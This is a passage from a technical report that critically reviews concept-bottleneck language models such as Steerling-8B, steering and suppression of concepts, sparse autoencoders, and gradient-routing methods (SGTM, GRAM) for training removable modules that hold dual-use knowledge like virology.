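The named neurons detected concepts almost perfectly with or without the adversarial classifier. On the encyclopedia entries, for example, they were right 99% of the time in both cases, but without the classifier, setting a neuron produced the intended kind of text only 21% of the time. So a neuron can detect a concept very accurately and still have very little influence on what the model writes, and anyone evaluating such a layer has to test detection and influence separately.

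Perplexity, the measure of fluency, doubled on Yelp reviews, although Sun and colleagues describe it as similar to that of an ordinary model. The adversarial method uses a linear classifier, so unlabelled neurons could still hold concept information in a form that such a classifier can't read. The steering task is also easy, because each concept is the label of a large share of the fine-tuning texts. To steer towards "sport", for example, the model has to write like the quarter of the news texts that have that label.

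A chatbot built the same way is closer to what an operator might want. Two of its four concept neurons indicate whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly. Its replies matched the operator's setting 91% of the time, so about one in eleven did not. Whoever controls the setting can also use it to request toxic replies.

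### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts rather than 14, and its developer, Guide Labs, trained it with them from the start of pretraining. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the model, and all its results below are the company's own.

No existing list of concepts covered everything in a pretraining corpus, so Guide Labs built a labelling pipeline called Atlas. The company first cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long. A language model gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "shiny-mechanics" for a passage about a Pokémon game. This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms. The company grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged those that overlapped.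 It then trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts and used that model to label about 11 billion chunks.

Names written by a language model can sound plausible without describing anything, so Guide Labs had human annotators check them. The annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks, and rated how well different names fitted. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This comparison covered 34 concepts, about a thousandth of the list, and did not test whether concepts were assigned to the right chunks. When a language model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new chunks, the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

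The choice of concepts may matter more to an operator than their accuracy. Nearly all of them are topics, and 38% belong to science. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only 8 concern alignment. An operator will easily find a concept for landlord and tenant law, but may not find one for telling users what they want to hear.

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It doesn't write strictly from left to right, but works on blocks of 64 tokens that start out masked, and can fill in several positions at each step. The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It splits each final hidden state $h$ into three parts:

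$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j .$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from the named concepts. Each has a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The second part, $\hat u$, has the same form but comes from 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which are unnamed and which the model develops during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In this report's terms, the unknown concepts and the residual are both side channels.

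The output layer is linear, so the logit of a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for that token. Suppose "tenant-landlord legal relations" has strength 0.8, and its vector has a product of 2 with the vector for the word "lease". The concept then contributes exactly 1.6 to the logit of "lease". Removing that contribution while leaving the other parts alone would cut the word's odds, relative to a word the concept does not affect, by a factor of about 5. The final version of the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts for each token, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

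In one example from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a user asks "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" and the model advises them to diversify. The concepts that contributed most to the selected passage include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These concepts describe the passage's topic and phrasing well, but an operator can't learn from them why the model advised against the plan.

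### Four losses and some borrowed answers

Guide Labs trains the model with four losses. The language-modelling loss measures how well it fills in masked tokens.

The concept loss compares the named concepts with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't show which words express the concept, so the model combines its strengths $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at every token $t$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

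$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_{t}(1-k_{c,t}).$$

With strengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 at three tokens, this gives $1-0.9\times0.9\times0.3\approx0.76$. The loss treats every concept without a label as absent, so when Atlas overlooks a concept, training wrongly pushes the model slightly toward treating it as absent.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the correctly labelled concepts leave out, which should shrink the residual. The independence loss penalises any correlation between $\hat u$ and $\hat k$, which discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the named ones. This loss serves the same purpose as the adversarial classifier in Sun and colleagues' generator and has the same weakness, because it only detects linear relationships.

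Early in training, the model's concept strengths are almost meaningless, and the language-modelling loss could train them to carry any useful information, whether or not it matches their names. Guide Labs therefore uses teacher forcing, which replaces the model's named concepts with the correct ones before they reach the output layer. It does this every time at first, and half the time from the middle of pretraining onwards. Koh and colleagues' independent training does this throughout, but a language model also has to be trained on its own predictions, because no one will supply the correct concepts when it is in use.

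The company tested the effect of teacher forcing on smaller models. It took the tokens that each concept's vector favours most and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well they matched the concept's name. With teacher forcing kept at one half, the rating rose to about 3.7. When the company let teacher forcing fall to zero during pretraining, the rating stalled near 2.6. The model's language ability was unaffected, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed that the concepts matched their names less well.

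### Turning a concept up

To amplify a concept, the operator adds its vector to the hidden states at all masked positions, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. Some vectors affect the logits more strongly than others, so Guide Labs scales each one so that its largest direct effect on any token equals a fixed value.

The company tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either score is low.

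| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was much worse. Even after further training, which included practice at responding to added concepts, steering only matched the results of prompting the earlier model. Steering can still be useful because a user can write a prompt that overrides the operator's prompt but has no access to the concept vectors. If an operator just wants the model to talk about something, though, prompting is simpler and gives better text.

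An earlier test had a similar outcome. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling-8B towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen attributes this control to the linear design of the concept layer, but the later results make that doubtful. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs explains that training had never included an added vector, so the model had no way to respond to one. The exact split of the logits applies only to the final step of the computation, and amplification starts several layers earlier. The vector therefore passes through ordinary transformer layers, whose response nobody can calculate in advance.

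### Turning a concept down

Operators concerned with safety will more often want to suppress a concept. The simplest way, described by Nguyen, is to set its strength to zero in the concept layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* combines two stronger measures, subtracting the concept's vector from the hidden states (the reverse of amplification) and lowering the logits of the words associated with the concept.

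The second measure needs some care. Let $a_v$ be the alignment of token $v$ with the concept, meaning the amount by which the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, raises that token's logit. Subtracting $s\,a_v$ from every logit, where $s$ is the suppression strength, lowers the tokens that the concept favours. But some tokens have negative alignment, and subtracting a negative number raises them. When Guide Labs tried this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, it made "ISBN" and "Publisher" less likely, but it also promoted "problem" and "breakpoints", which have nothing to do with publishing. The solution is to subtract only positive alignments:

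$$\ell_v\;\to\;\ell_v-s\,\max(0,a_v).$$

The function $\max(0,a)$ is known as a ReLU, so the company calls this ReLU-gated suppression. With a strength of 3, three tokens with different alignments change as follows:

| Alignment of the token | Change with plain subtraction | Change with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | +3 | 0 |

Adding 3 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 20 relative to a token whose logit stays the same, which is enough to fill a text with irrelevant words. The gate prevents this, but it suppresses the intended words as strongly as the irrelevant ones.

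However, the formula doesn't include the concept's current strength $k_c$, so it lowers the same words by the same amount everywhere, even in text unrelated to the concept. "Press" is one of the words it lowers for publishing, so the model would also become less likely to begin an instruction with "Press the button". This part of the method amounts to a weighted list of discouraged words, which a developer could apply to any language model after finding suitable weights.

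There is also less evidence for suppression than for amplification. The steering scores in both documents measure amplification. For suppression, Nguyen gives one example, a prompt about a landlord who won't return a deposit, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* shows the effect on the logits for the publishing concept. Neither reports how often suppression succeeds.

Even a high success rate would not show that the model had lost the knowledge. The transformer layers beneath the concept layer keep whatever they learned about viruses or tenancy law, and the model can use it without using the suppressed words. For example, a model asked whether a certain mutation would make a virus spread faster can answer "yes" without any virology vocabulary. Suppression might stop a model from explaining a subject at length, but that is much weaker control than removing its knowledge of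 the subject.

### How much passes through the named concepts?

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, argues that editing concepts changes what the model really does, because over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer. The later technical account puts the figure at 0.876 for the final model. It defines the score as

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}.$$

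This score counts the unknown concepts together with the named ones. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a logit, the unknown concepts 6 and the residual 1, the score is 7/8, or 0.875. It would be the same if the named concepts contributed 6 and the unknown ones 1. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether the model is largely unreadable, as in the first case, or largely readable, as in the second. Since the company has released the weights, an evaluator could find out by computing the share of $|\hat k\cdot W_y|$ alone.

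The three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state, however good or bad the concepts are, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The exact split is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good. If someone replaced the vector for tenancy law with random numbers, the residual would change to compensate, and the unedited model would write exactly the same text, though the explanation of that text would change.

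A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under the title *Steerling-8B*, raised a related worry that training on concept labels might make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong for the final step, where editing a concept's term changes the logit by a known amount. But the split alone can't rule out that the output depends mostly on something other than the concepts. Training has to prevent that, and Guide Labs does this partly by randomly dropping the residual so that the model learns to predict without it.

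This seems to have worked for the concept layer as a whole. When Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model, scores on several benchmarks hardly changed. Smaller models trained without a residual did clearly worse, so the residual may matter more during training than afterwards. Removing the unknown concepts as well would test how much the model can do with the named ones alone.

Other measurements suggest that the names are more accurate. The model detects named concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962, and its favoured tokens match the concepts' names with an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. In a series of smaller models, these matches and the contribution score both improved with more training compute, though at full size both were slightly below the values Guide Labs had extrapolated. The names therefore probably describe most of the concepts reasonably well. However, the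 results for Sun and colleagues' generator show that a model can detect concepts well and still provide only weak control over them.

### Fitting the handle after training

Developers who build a concept layer into pretraining must choose the list of concepts before using most of the compute. The alternative is to look for usable concepts in a finished model, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Ideally, each number represents one recognisable concept, and an operator can steer the model by changing that number.

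Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how often turning up a named neuron makes a model report the named concept, using an image encoder rather than a language model. For each of their autoencoder's 65,536 neurons, an automatic tool found the best-matching name and scored the match. The researchers then set the neuron to a high value while a vision-language model processed a blank white image, asked the model to say in one word what it saw, and compared the answer with the neuron's name. A neuron named "dishwasher" passed when the model answered "dishwasher", whereas one named "plant" produced "fruit".

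Only 18.84% of the neurons scored above average on both interpretability and steering. Because the cut-off is relative, this figure does not measure how many neurons are good enough to use. Among neurons that were easy to interpret, 49% also steered well, compared with 41% of the rest, so interpretability was a weak predictor of steering. The autoencoder also lacked many concepts that a user might want, covering 73% of one list of image concepts and 55% of another.

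Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy combines the two approaches. They keep the 30,000 most useful neurons, delete the rest, and add a small concept layer for the names on the user's list that the remaining neurons don't cover. They train only this new layer, without changing the underlying model. On a scale from 0 to 1, one vision-language model's average interpretability score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and its steering scores rose from about 0.20 to 0.25 or slightly more.

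Much of that gain came from deleting bad neurons. The new named neurons were the easiest to interpret, scoring 0.323 compared with 0.238 for the neurons the researchers kept, but they steered slightly less well (0.231 against 0.263 in one test). Choosing the names in advance gave the user the desired concepts but not better control over them. Applying the exact figures to text models would be risky, but the method has a clear advantage over Steerling-8B's because an operator who needs a new concept can train another small layer instead of another language model.

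In return, a built-in layer gives each named concept a definite place, fixed before training. An ordinary model may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, and turning them all down could disturb whatever else they do. It is not yet known whether built-in concepts are easier to control in practice. The most useful experiment would be to train two language models on the same data, one with a concept layer and one without, add the best available concept controls to the ordinary model after training, and compare how well the same list of concepts can be suppressed in each.

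## Training removable modules for chosen kinds of knowledge

Suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B leaves the underlying knowledge in place. An operator can switch off the knowledge itself only if it is stored in separate weights. Gradient routing stores it there during training by using each text's label to determine which weights the text can update. Researchers have developed three main versions of gradient routing for language models since 2024. Only the latest, GRAM, works well whether the chosen knowledge is on or off.

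### Gradient routing

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient for every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the backward pass. They replaced the output $a$ of a chosen neuron with

$$m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The expression always equals $a$, so the prediction is the same whatever $m$ is. If $m$ is 1, the weights that feed the neuron learn as usual, and if $m$ is 0, they learn nothing through that neuron. The developer sets $m$ for each text or each word.

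In one demonstration, the researchers pretrained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the middle layers' training updates from the word "California" through only one of the numbers in the hidden state. After training, that number was most closely tied to "California", as intended. The next closest words were "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. Raising the number made the model write about California. Routing one word had therefore drawn related knowledge to the same place, which becomes important when labels are missing.

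Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate to remove knowledge from a model. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the total.

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers before training starts.
2. Route: train the model on all the stories, but on selected words in the forest stories, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers. The rate can even be negative, which makes these neurons worse at predicting the words.
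3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labelled, removal by data filtering held up best against retraining. When some labels were missing, the Expand, Route, Ablate method removed more than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at all the other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

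In a larger test, the researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons severely damaged the model, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After some retraining on both, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. This difference is weaker evidence of selective removal than it looks, because the retraining used 32 steps of varied web text but only two biology documents. A part also isn't really switchable if the model needs retraining each time someone turns it off.

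*Selective modularity*, a research agenda that builds on this work, describes how to reduce the damage by occasionally training the model with the extra neurons removed, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. It also warns that this is risky when labels are unreliable, since training on a mislabelled text would store harmful knowledge in the weights that remain after the deletion.

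### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made training without the removable part a regular feature of a method they call selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In every layer they reserved one attention head (one of the parallel units of the attention part) and 64 MLP neurons for the target subject. The training then depends on the label:

| Training text | Weights that run | Weights that learn |
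|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as general | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

SGTM also applies its masks to the gradients of weights rather than the outputs of neurons. Masking a neuron's output stops gradients from reaching earlier layers through that neuron, which disrupts the training of other weights. It also leaves the neuron's outgoing weights free to learn the target subject.

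Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled, as an imperfect classifier would. With 20% unlabelled, the model trained normally on 144 million tokens of Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and just 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these are tiny. With data filtering, the share is 100% by definition, because every story the filter misses goes into ordinary training.

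The next test was more realistic. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then converted each model's loss into the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would be enough to reach it:

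| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, reserved weights deleted | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on other subjects because they used the compute saved on biology to train more on everything else. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter but kept much more of the neighbouring sciences. The researchers attribute this to biology in articles with other labels, such as an article on a drug that explains how cells take it up. A filter must keep or discard the whole article, whereas SGTM can learn the biology in it mostly with the reserved weights.

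However, SGTM with these settings makes a poor switch. With the reserved weights still in place, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, presumably because so few weights had to learn the whole subject. A vetted laboratory would therefore have received a model that was bad at biology. When the researchers reserved more neurons and let biology texts update some of the shared weights too, the figure rose to 70% before deletion and fell to 12% after it. Letting the shared weights learn more of a subject thus improves the model with the switch on, but also leaves it with more knowledge of that subject when the switch is off.

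### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, tries to get a good result in both positions. With only virology on, the masked sum given earlier reduces to the general-purpose part, called the core, plus one module:

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+E_{\text{virology}}(h_{\text{in}}),$$

and with every module off, only the core's term remains. In the model with 800 million parameters, the core of each block has 6,400 neurons and each module has 640. Attention, the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token) and the output layer have no separate modules, so they count as part of the core.

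A mixture-of-experts model also divides its MLP blocks into parts, but it learns for itself which of them should process each token. In GRAM, the label on the data decides this during training, and the operator decides it in use. Each training batch contains one kind of text, and two probabilities, $p_{\text{cr}}$ and $p_{\text{as}}$, determine what happens to it:

| Batch | How often | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
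|---|---|---|---|
| General text | $1-p_{\text{cr}}$ | Core | Core |
| General text | $p_{\text{cr}}$ | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology | $p_{\text{as}}$ | Core and virology module | Both |
| Virology | $1-p_{\text{as}}$ | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

Anthropic's post simplifies this by describing the general-purpose weights as frozen whenever the model trains on virology. In the tests on real dual-use data, $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so these weights still learned from half of the virology batches.

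### The compute ratio

To choose these settings and compare methods, Roland and colleagues convert losses into a compute ratio. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size, on all the data. If $s(\ell)$ is the training step at which the baseline had loss $\ell$ on some kind of text, then a model with loss $\ell$ on that text has the ratio

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{s(\ell)}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})},$$

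where $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ is the finished baseline's loss. Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss on virology papers that the baseline had reached at step 6,000. The ratio is then 6,000/10,000, or 0.6.

To find $s(\ell)$, the researchers measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training, fit the curve $L(s)=A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$ to these measurements, and solve it for $s$. The curve continues beyond the end of training, so a model that beats the finished baseline gets a ratio above 1. They use $s$ instead of comparing losses directly because loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a drop of 0.1 might take a few hundred steps early in training and many thousands near the end.

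Virology papers consist largely of ordinary scientific English, which a model can learn elsewhere, so even a model trained without any virology papers (a filtered model) scores well above zero. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of virology, and the realistic target when a module is off is the filtered model's score.

### Settings that are too high or too low

Roland and colleagues call $p_{\text{as}}$ the auxiliary spread. On children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 improved the average ratio on topics whose modules were on from 0.88 to 1.04, and performance on general text improved a little too. But the ratio on topics whose modules were off rose slightly more, from 0.69 to 0.89, so the model kept much more of the knowledge that switching them off was meant to remove. The gap between on and off narrowed from 0.19 to 0.15. SGTM has the same trade-off, but here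 a single number controls it.

The other setting, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is the core robustness. If it is zero, the modules never run on general text during training, and turning one on later interferes with the core, lowering the ratio on general text from 0.98 to 0.87. If it is 1, the core always has a module running beside it and comes to depend on it, so the ratio with every module off dropped to 0.79. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 whether every module was off or one was on. Raising the setting also made the modules slightly worse at their own topics, probably because they used more of their capacity on general text. The researchers recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for the spread and 0.2 to 0.5 for the robustness.

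### Children's stories

The main test on children's stories used 2 million of them, written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. Four topics had modules and the other 44 were general text. The model had 26 million parameters. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one on the general topics alone and one for each combination of the general topics with a single extra topic. The ratios were:

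| Topic | GRAM, all modules off | Filtered model that never saw it | GRAM, its module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Turning a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on the topic, which is the central claim for GRAM. The ratio on general text was 0.94, compared with an average of 0.96 for the filtered models. Turning a module off also changed what the model wrote. Given the start of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound, the model with the alien module on continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it continued with tiny robots working in the fields.

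But the switch for bygone eras did almost nothing. Its ratio was 0.93 with the module on and 0.90 with it off. Filtering did little better, so the problem lies with the topic. The other 44 topics presumably contain enough castles and old villages to teach the model most of what it needs to write a story about the past. A module can therefore work as designed and still give a developer no useful control.

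When the researchers increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, the ratio stayed near 0.9 for topics that were on and between about 0.65 and 0.74 for topics that were off. The total amount of text with modules stayed the same, so each module had less to learn from.

### Four dual-use subjects

The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp, a programming language, stood in for specialised software. The general text included papers on other subjects, converted in the same way as the virology papers, so that learning what a scientific paper looks like would not count as learning a module's subject.

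Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. One was filtering, with a separate model for each profile. Another was a filtered base model, trained on general text only and then frozen, with a LoRA adapter for each subject. The last was MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. These are the average compute ratios over five profiles (every subject off, or one on):

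| Method | General text | Subjects left on | Subjects turned off | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Filtered base with LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 1 |

MaxEnt appears to remove the most knowledge, but brief fine-tuning undid most of its effect and much less of the other methods' effects. The three methods that keep a subject out of the core remove it about equally well. GRAM seems to do better than filtering on the subjects left on, and the researchers suggest that learning several subjects together helps. However, GRAM also trained on batches from these subjects three or four times as often as they occur in the data, so the gap is not good evidence that GRAM is better.

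The ratios for subjects turned off also vary widely around their average. With only the virology module on, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp looks unlike other programming languages, so a model without the Lisp module can hardly predict it. On cybersecurity papers, the model without the cybersecurity module did as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training. The published averages imply a ratio of roughly 0.7 for virology with its own module off.

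The loss of specialist knowledge may be greater than the ratio of 0.7 suggests, because the ratio counts every word equally and most words in a virology paper are not about viruses. Roland and colleagues looked at individual words in a few sentences. In one about how a herpes virus lies dormant, turning the module off made "latency", "expression" and "viral" much harder to predict, but left the ordinary words about as easy as before. The researchers didn't ask the models any virology questions, which would have been a more direct test, so nobody knows how much useful help a model could still give with the module off.

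A module can also be partly on. When the researchers multiplied its output by a number between 0 and 1, the ratio for its subject rose smoothly with that number, while results on general text stayed the same. An operator could use this to grant partial access, though it is hard to say what a model with partial knowledge of a subject such as virology should be allowed to do.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

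For the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes on the same mixture of subjects, with more data for larger models. They measured the profile with only virology on, so the subjects turned off were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Five of the seven sizes show the trend:

| Parameters | GRAM: general text | GRAM: virology, on | GRAM: subjects off | Filtering: subjects off | LoRA: subjects off |
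|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 200 million | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 800 million | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 2 billion | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 5 billion | 0.96 | 1.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The ratio for subjects turned off fell steadily as models grew, and by 800 million parameters GRAM had caught up with filtering. The researchers speculate that small models spend most of their training learning general language, which helps with every subject, while larger models go on to learn more subject-specific knowledge that general text can't supply.

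The falling ratio is good news for the method, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem because it compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. If a certain level of skill in cybersecurity is dangerous, a large enough model could reach it even with the module off.

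The virology score of 1.51 at 5 billion parameters is an anomaly. It would suggest that the model was as good at virology as a baseline trained about 50% longer, but a change in the training code caused the high score. Large models train on batches too big to process at once, so the code adds up the gradients from several smaller batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text got mixed into the modules' updates and diluted them. To compensate, Roland and colleagues used the specialist text three or four times as often. They fixed the mixing for the largest model but kept the extra specialist text, so the virology module learned more than they had intended.

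A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without any extra specialist text, the fix raised the ratio for subjects left on from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed the ratio for subjects turned off. The researchers believe that with suitable settings the largest model would have scored about the same as filtering, which got 1.01. They trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so they have no estimate of how much these results vary by chance.

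### Sixteen profiles, and the comparison with LoRA

Each of the four modules can be switched on or off independently, so one model has $2\times2\times2\times2=16$ capability profiles, and each additional module doubles that number. A hospital might get only virology, while a government laboratory might get both virology and nuclear physics. Filtering would need a separately trained model for each profile.

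This only works if modules combine well, and GRAM never trains with two modules on at once when the data is fully labelled. Roland and colleagues tested the most demanding combination, with all four modules on. The ratio for virology was 0.95, compared with 0.99 when virology was on alone, and the ratio for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. With all four LoRA adapters on instead, the ratio fell more, from 0.95 to 0.78 for virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 for general text. This test and the five profiles in the main test cover 6 of the 16 possible combinations. The other ten, with two or three modules on, remain untested, though many customers would presumably want them.

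The researchers have no clear explanation for GRAM's advantage here. One possibility is that GRAM's core learns to work with different modules, whereas each adapter learns to correct a frozen base model by itself. Adding four such corrections would then produce hidden states unlike any in training. The type of added part doesn't seem to matter much. In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the adapters as small MLPs, and the results depended on how they had trained the parts rather than on their type.

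The case for GRAM over LoRA is weak for an operator who needs only one subject at a time. In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Roland and colleagues called the method GR-MoE and described it as better than LoRA at preserving capabilities, but in the final version the two are about equal in the main test. LoRA is also simpler, because a developer can pretrain the base model in the ordinary way and add another subject later. The test may have favoured LoRA, though, because it used only 40 million tokens per subject. A small adapter has enough capacity for that much data, but it might fall behind with much more.

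### Half the labels missing

All of these GRAM results depend on every text having the right label, which no developer could achieve for trillions of tokens. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they ran and trained the core and every module whenever a batch had no label. They also made the modules much smaller, because the original design did not perform well in this setting.

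With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99. Filtering did badly because half of the virology papers were in its training data. GRAM's core could learn from the same papers, so its much better result still needs explaining.

The proposed reason is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In their account, labelled virology papers first give the virology module features that are useful for virology in general. The module also runs on unlabelled virology papers, where those features help predict the text. This reduces the error, so the core has less to learn.

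When the model's error on a word is smaller, the core's weights get a weaker training signal from that word. If the model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's logit is $p-1$. Suppose the core alone would give "capsid" (the shell of a virus) a probability of 0.1, and the module raises this to 0.9. The gradient shrinks from $-0.9$ to $-0.1$, so the signal to the core's weights is only about a ninth as strong as it would be without the module.

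Several results fit this account. Routing "California" to one part of a model also brought "Oregon" into that part. In the virology test, removal worked almost as well on words that Cloud and colleagues had not routed as on the 20 they had. They also found no such benefit in DEMix, an earlier design in which only one part of each layer runs at a time, so a specialised part cannot help with an unlabelled text.

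The most direct evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues, who measured how strongly each text would change each group of weights in a model trained with SGTM. Without any masks, Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, as absorption predicts. Puzzlingly, it also changed the other weights almost as strongly as English text did, even though the model retained hardly any Spanish after the researchers deleted the reserved weights. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but they didn't measure direction.

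Roland and colleagues also say they don't know whether absorption would hold up as the explanation under direct investigation, or whether the advantage persists outside the conditions they tested. The missing labels in their tests were missing at random, but a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, such as veterinary reports about bird flu. The module might then fail to absorb those documents because no labelled examples were similar enough to them.

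A wrong label is also worse than a missing one. When GRAM trains on a virology paper labelled as general text, the virology module is usually off. With a core robustness of 0.2 and four modules to choose from, the module would be on for only 5% of such batches, so it could absorb very little. *Selective modularity* warned about this danger, which follows from the same step that lets the core work well without the modules. A developer could reduce the risk by labelling a text as general only when the classifier is confident and leaving the rest unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues did something similar with Wikipedia, treating only a tenth of the articles outside biology as general and leaving the others unlabelled.

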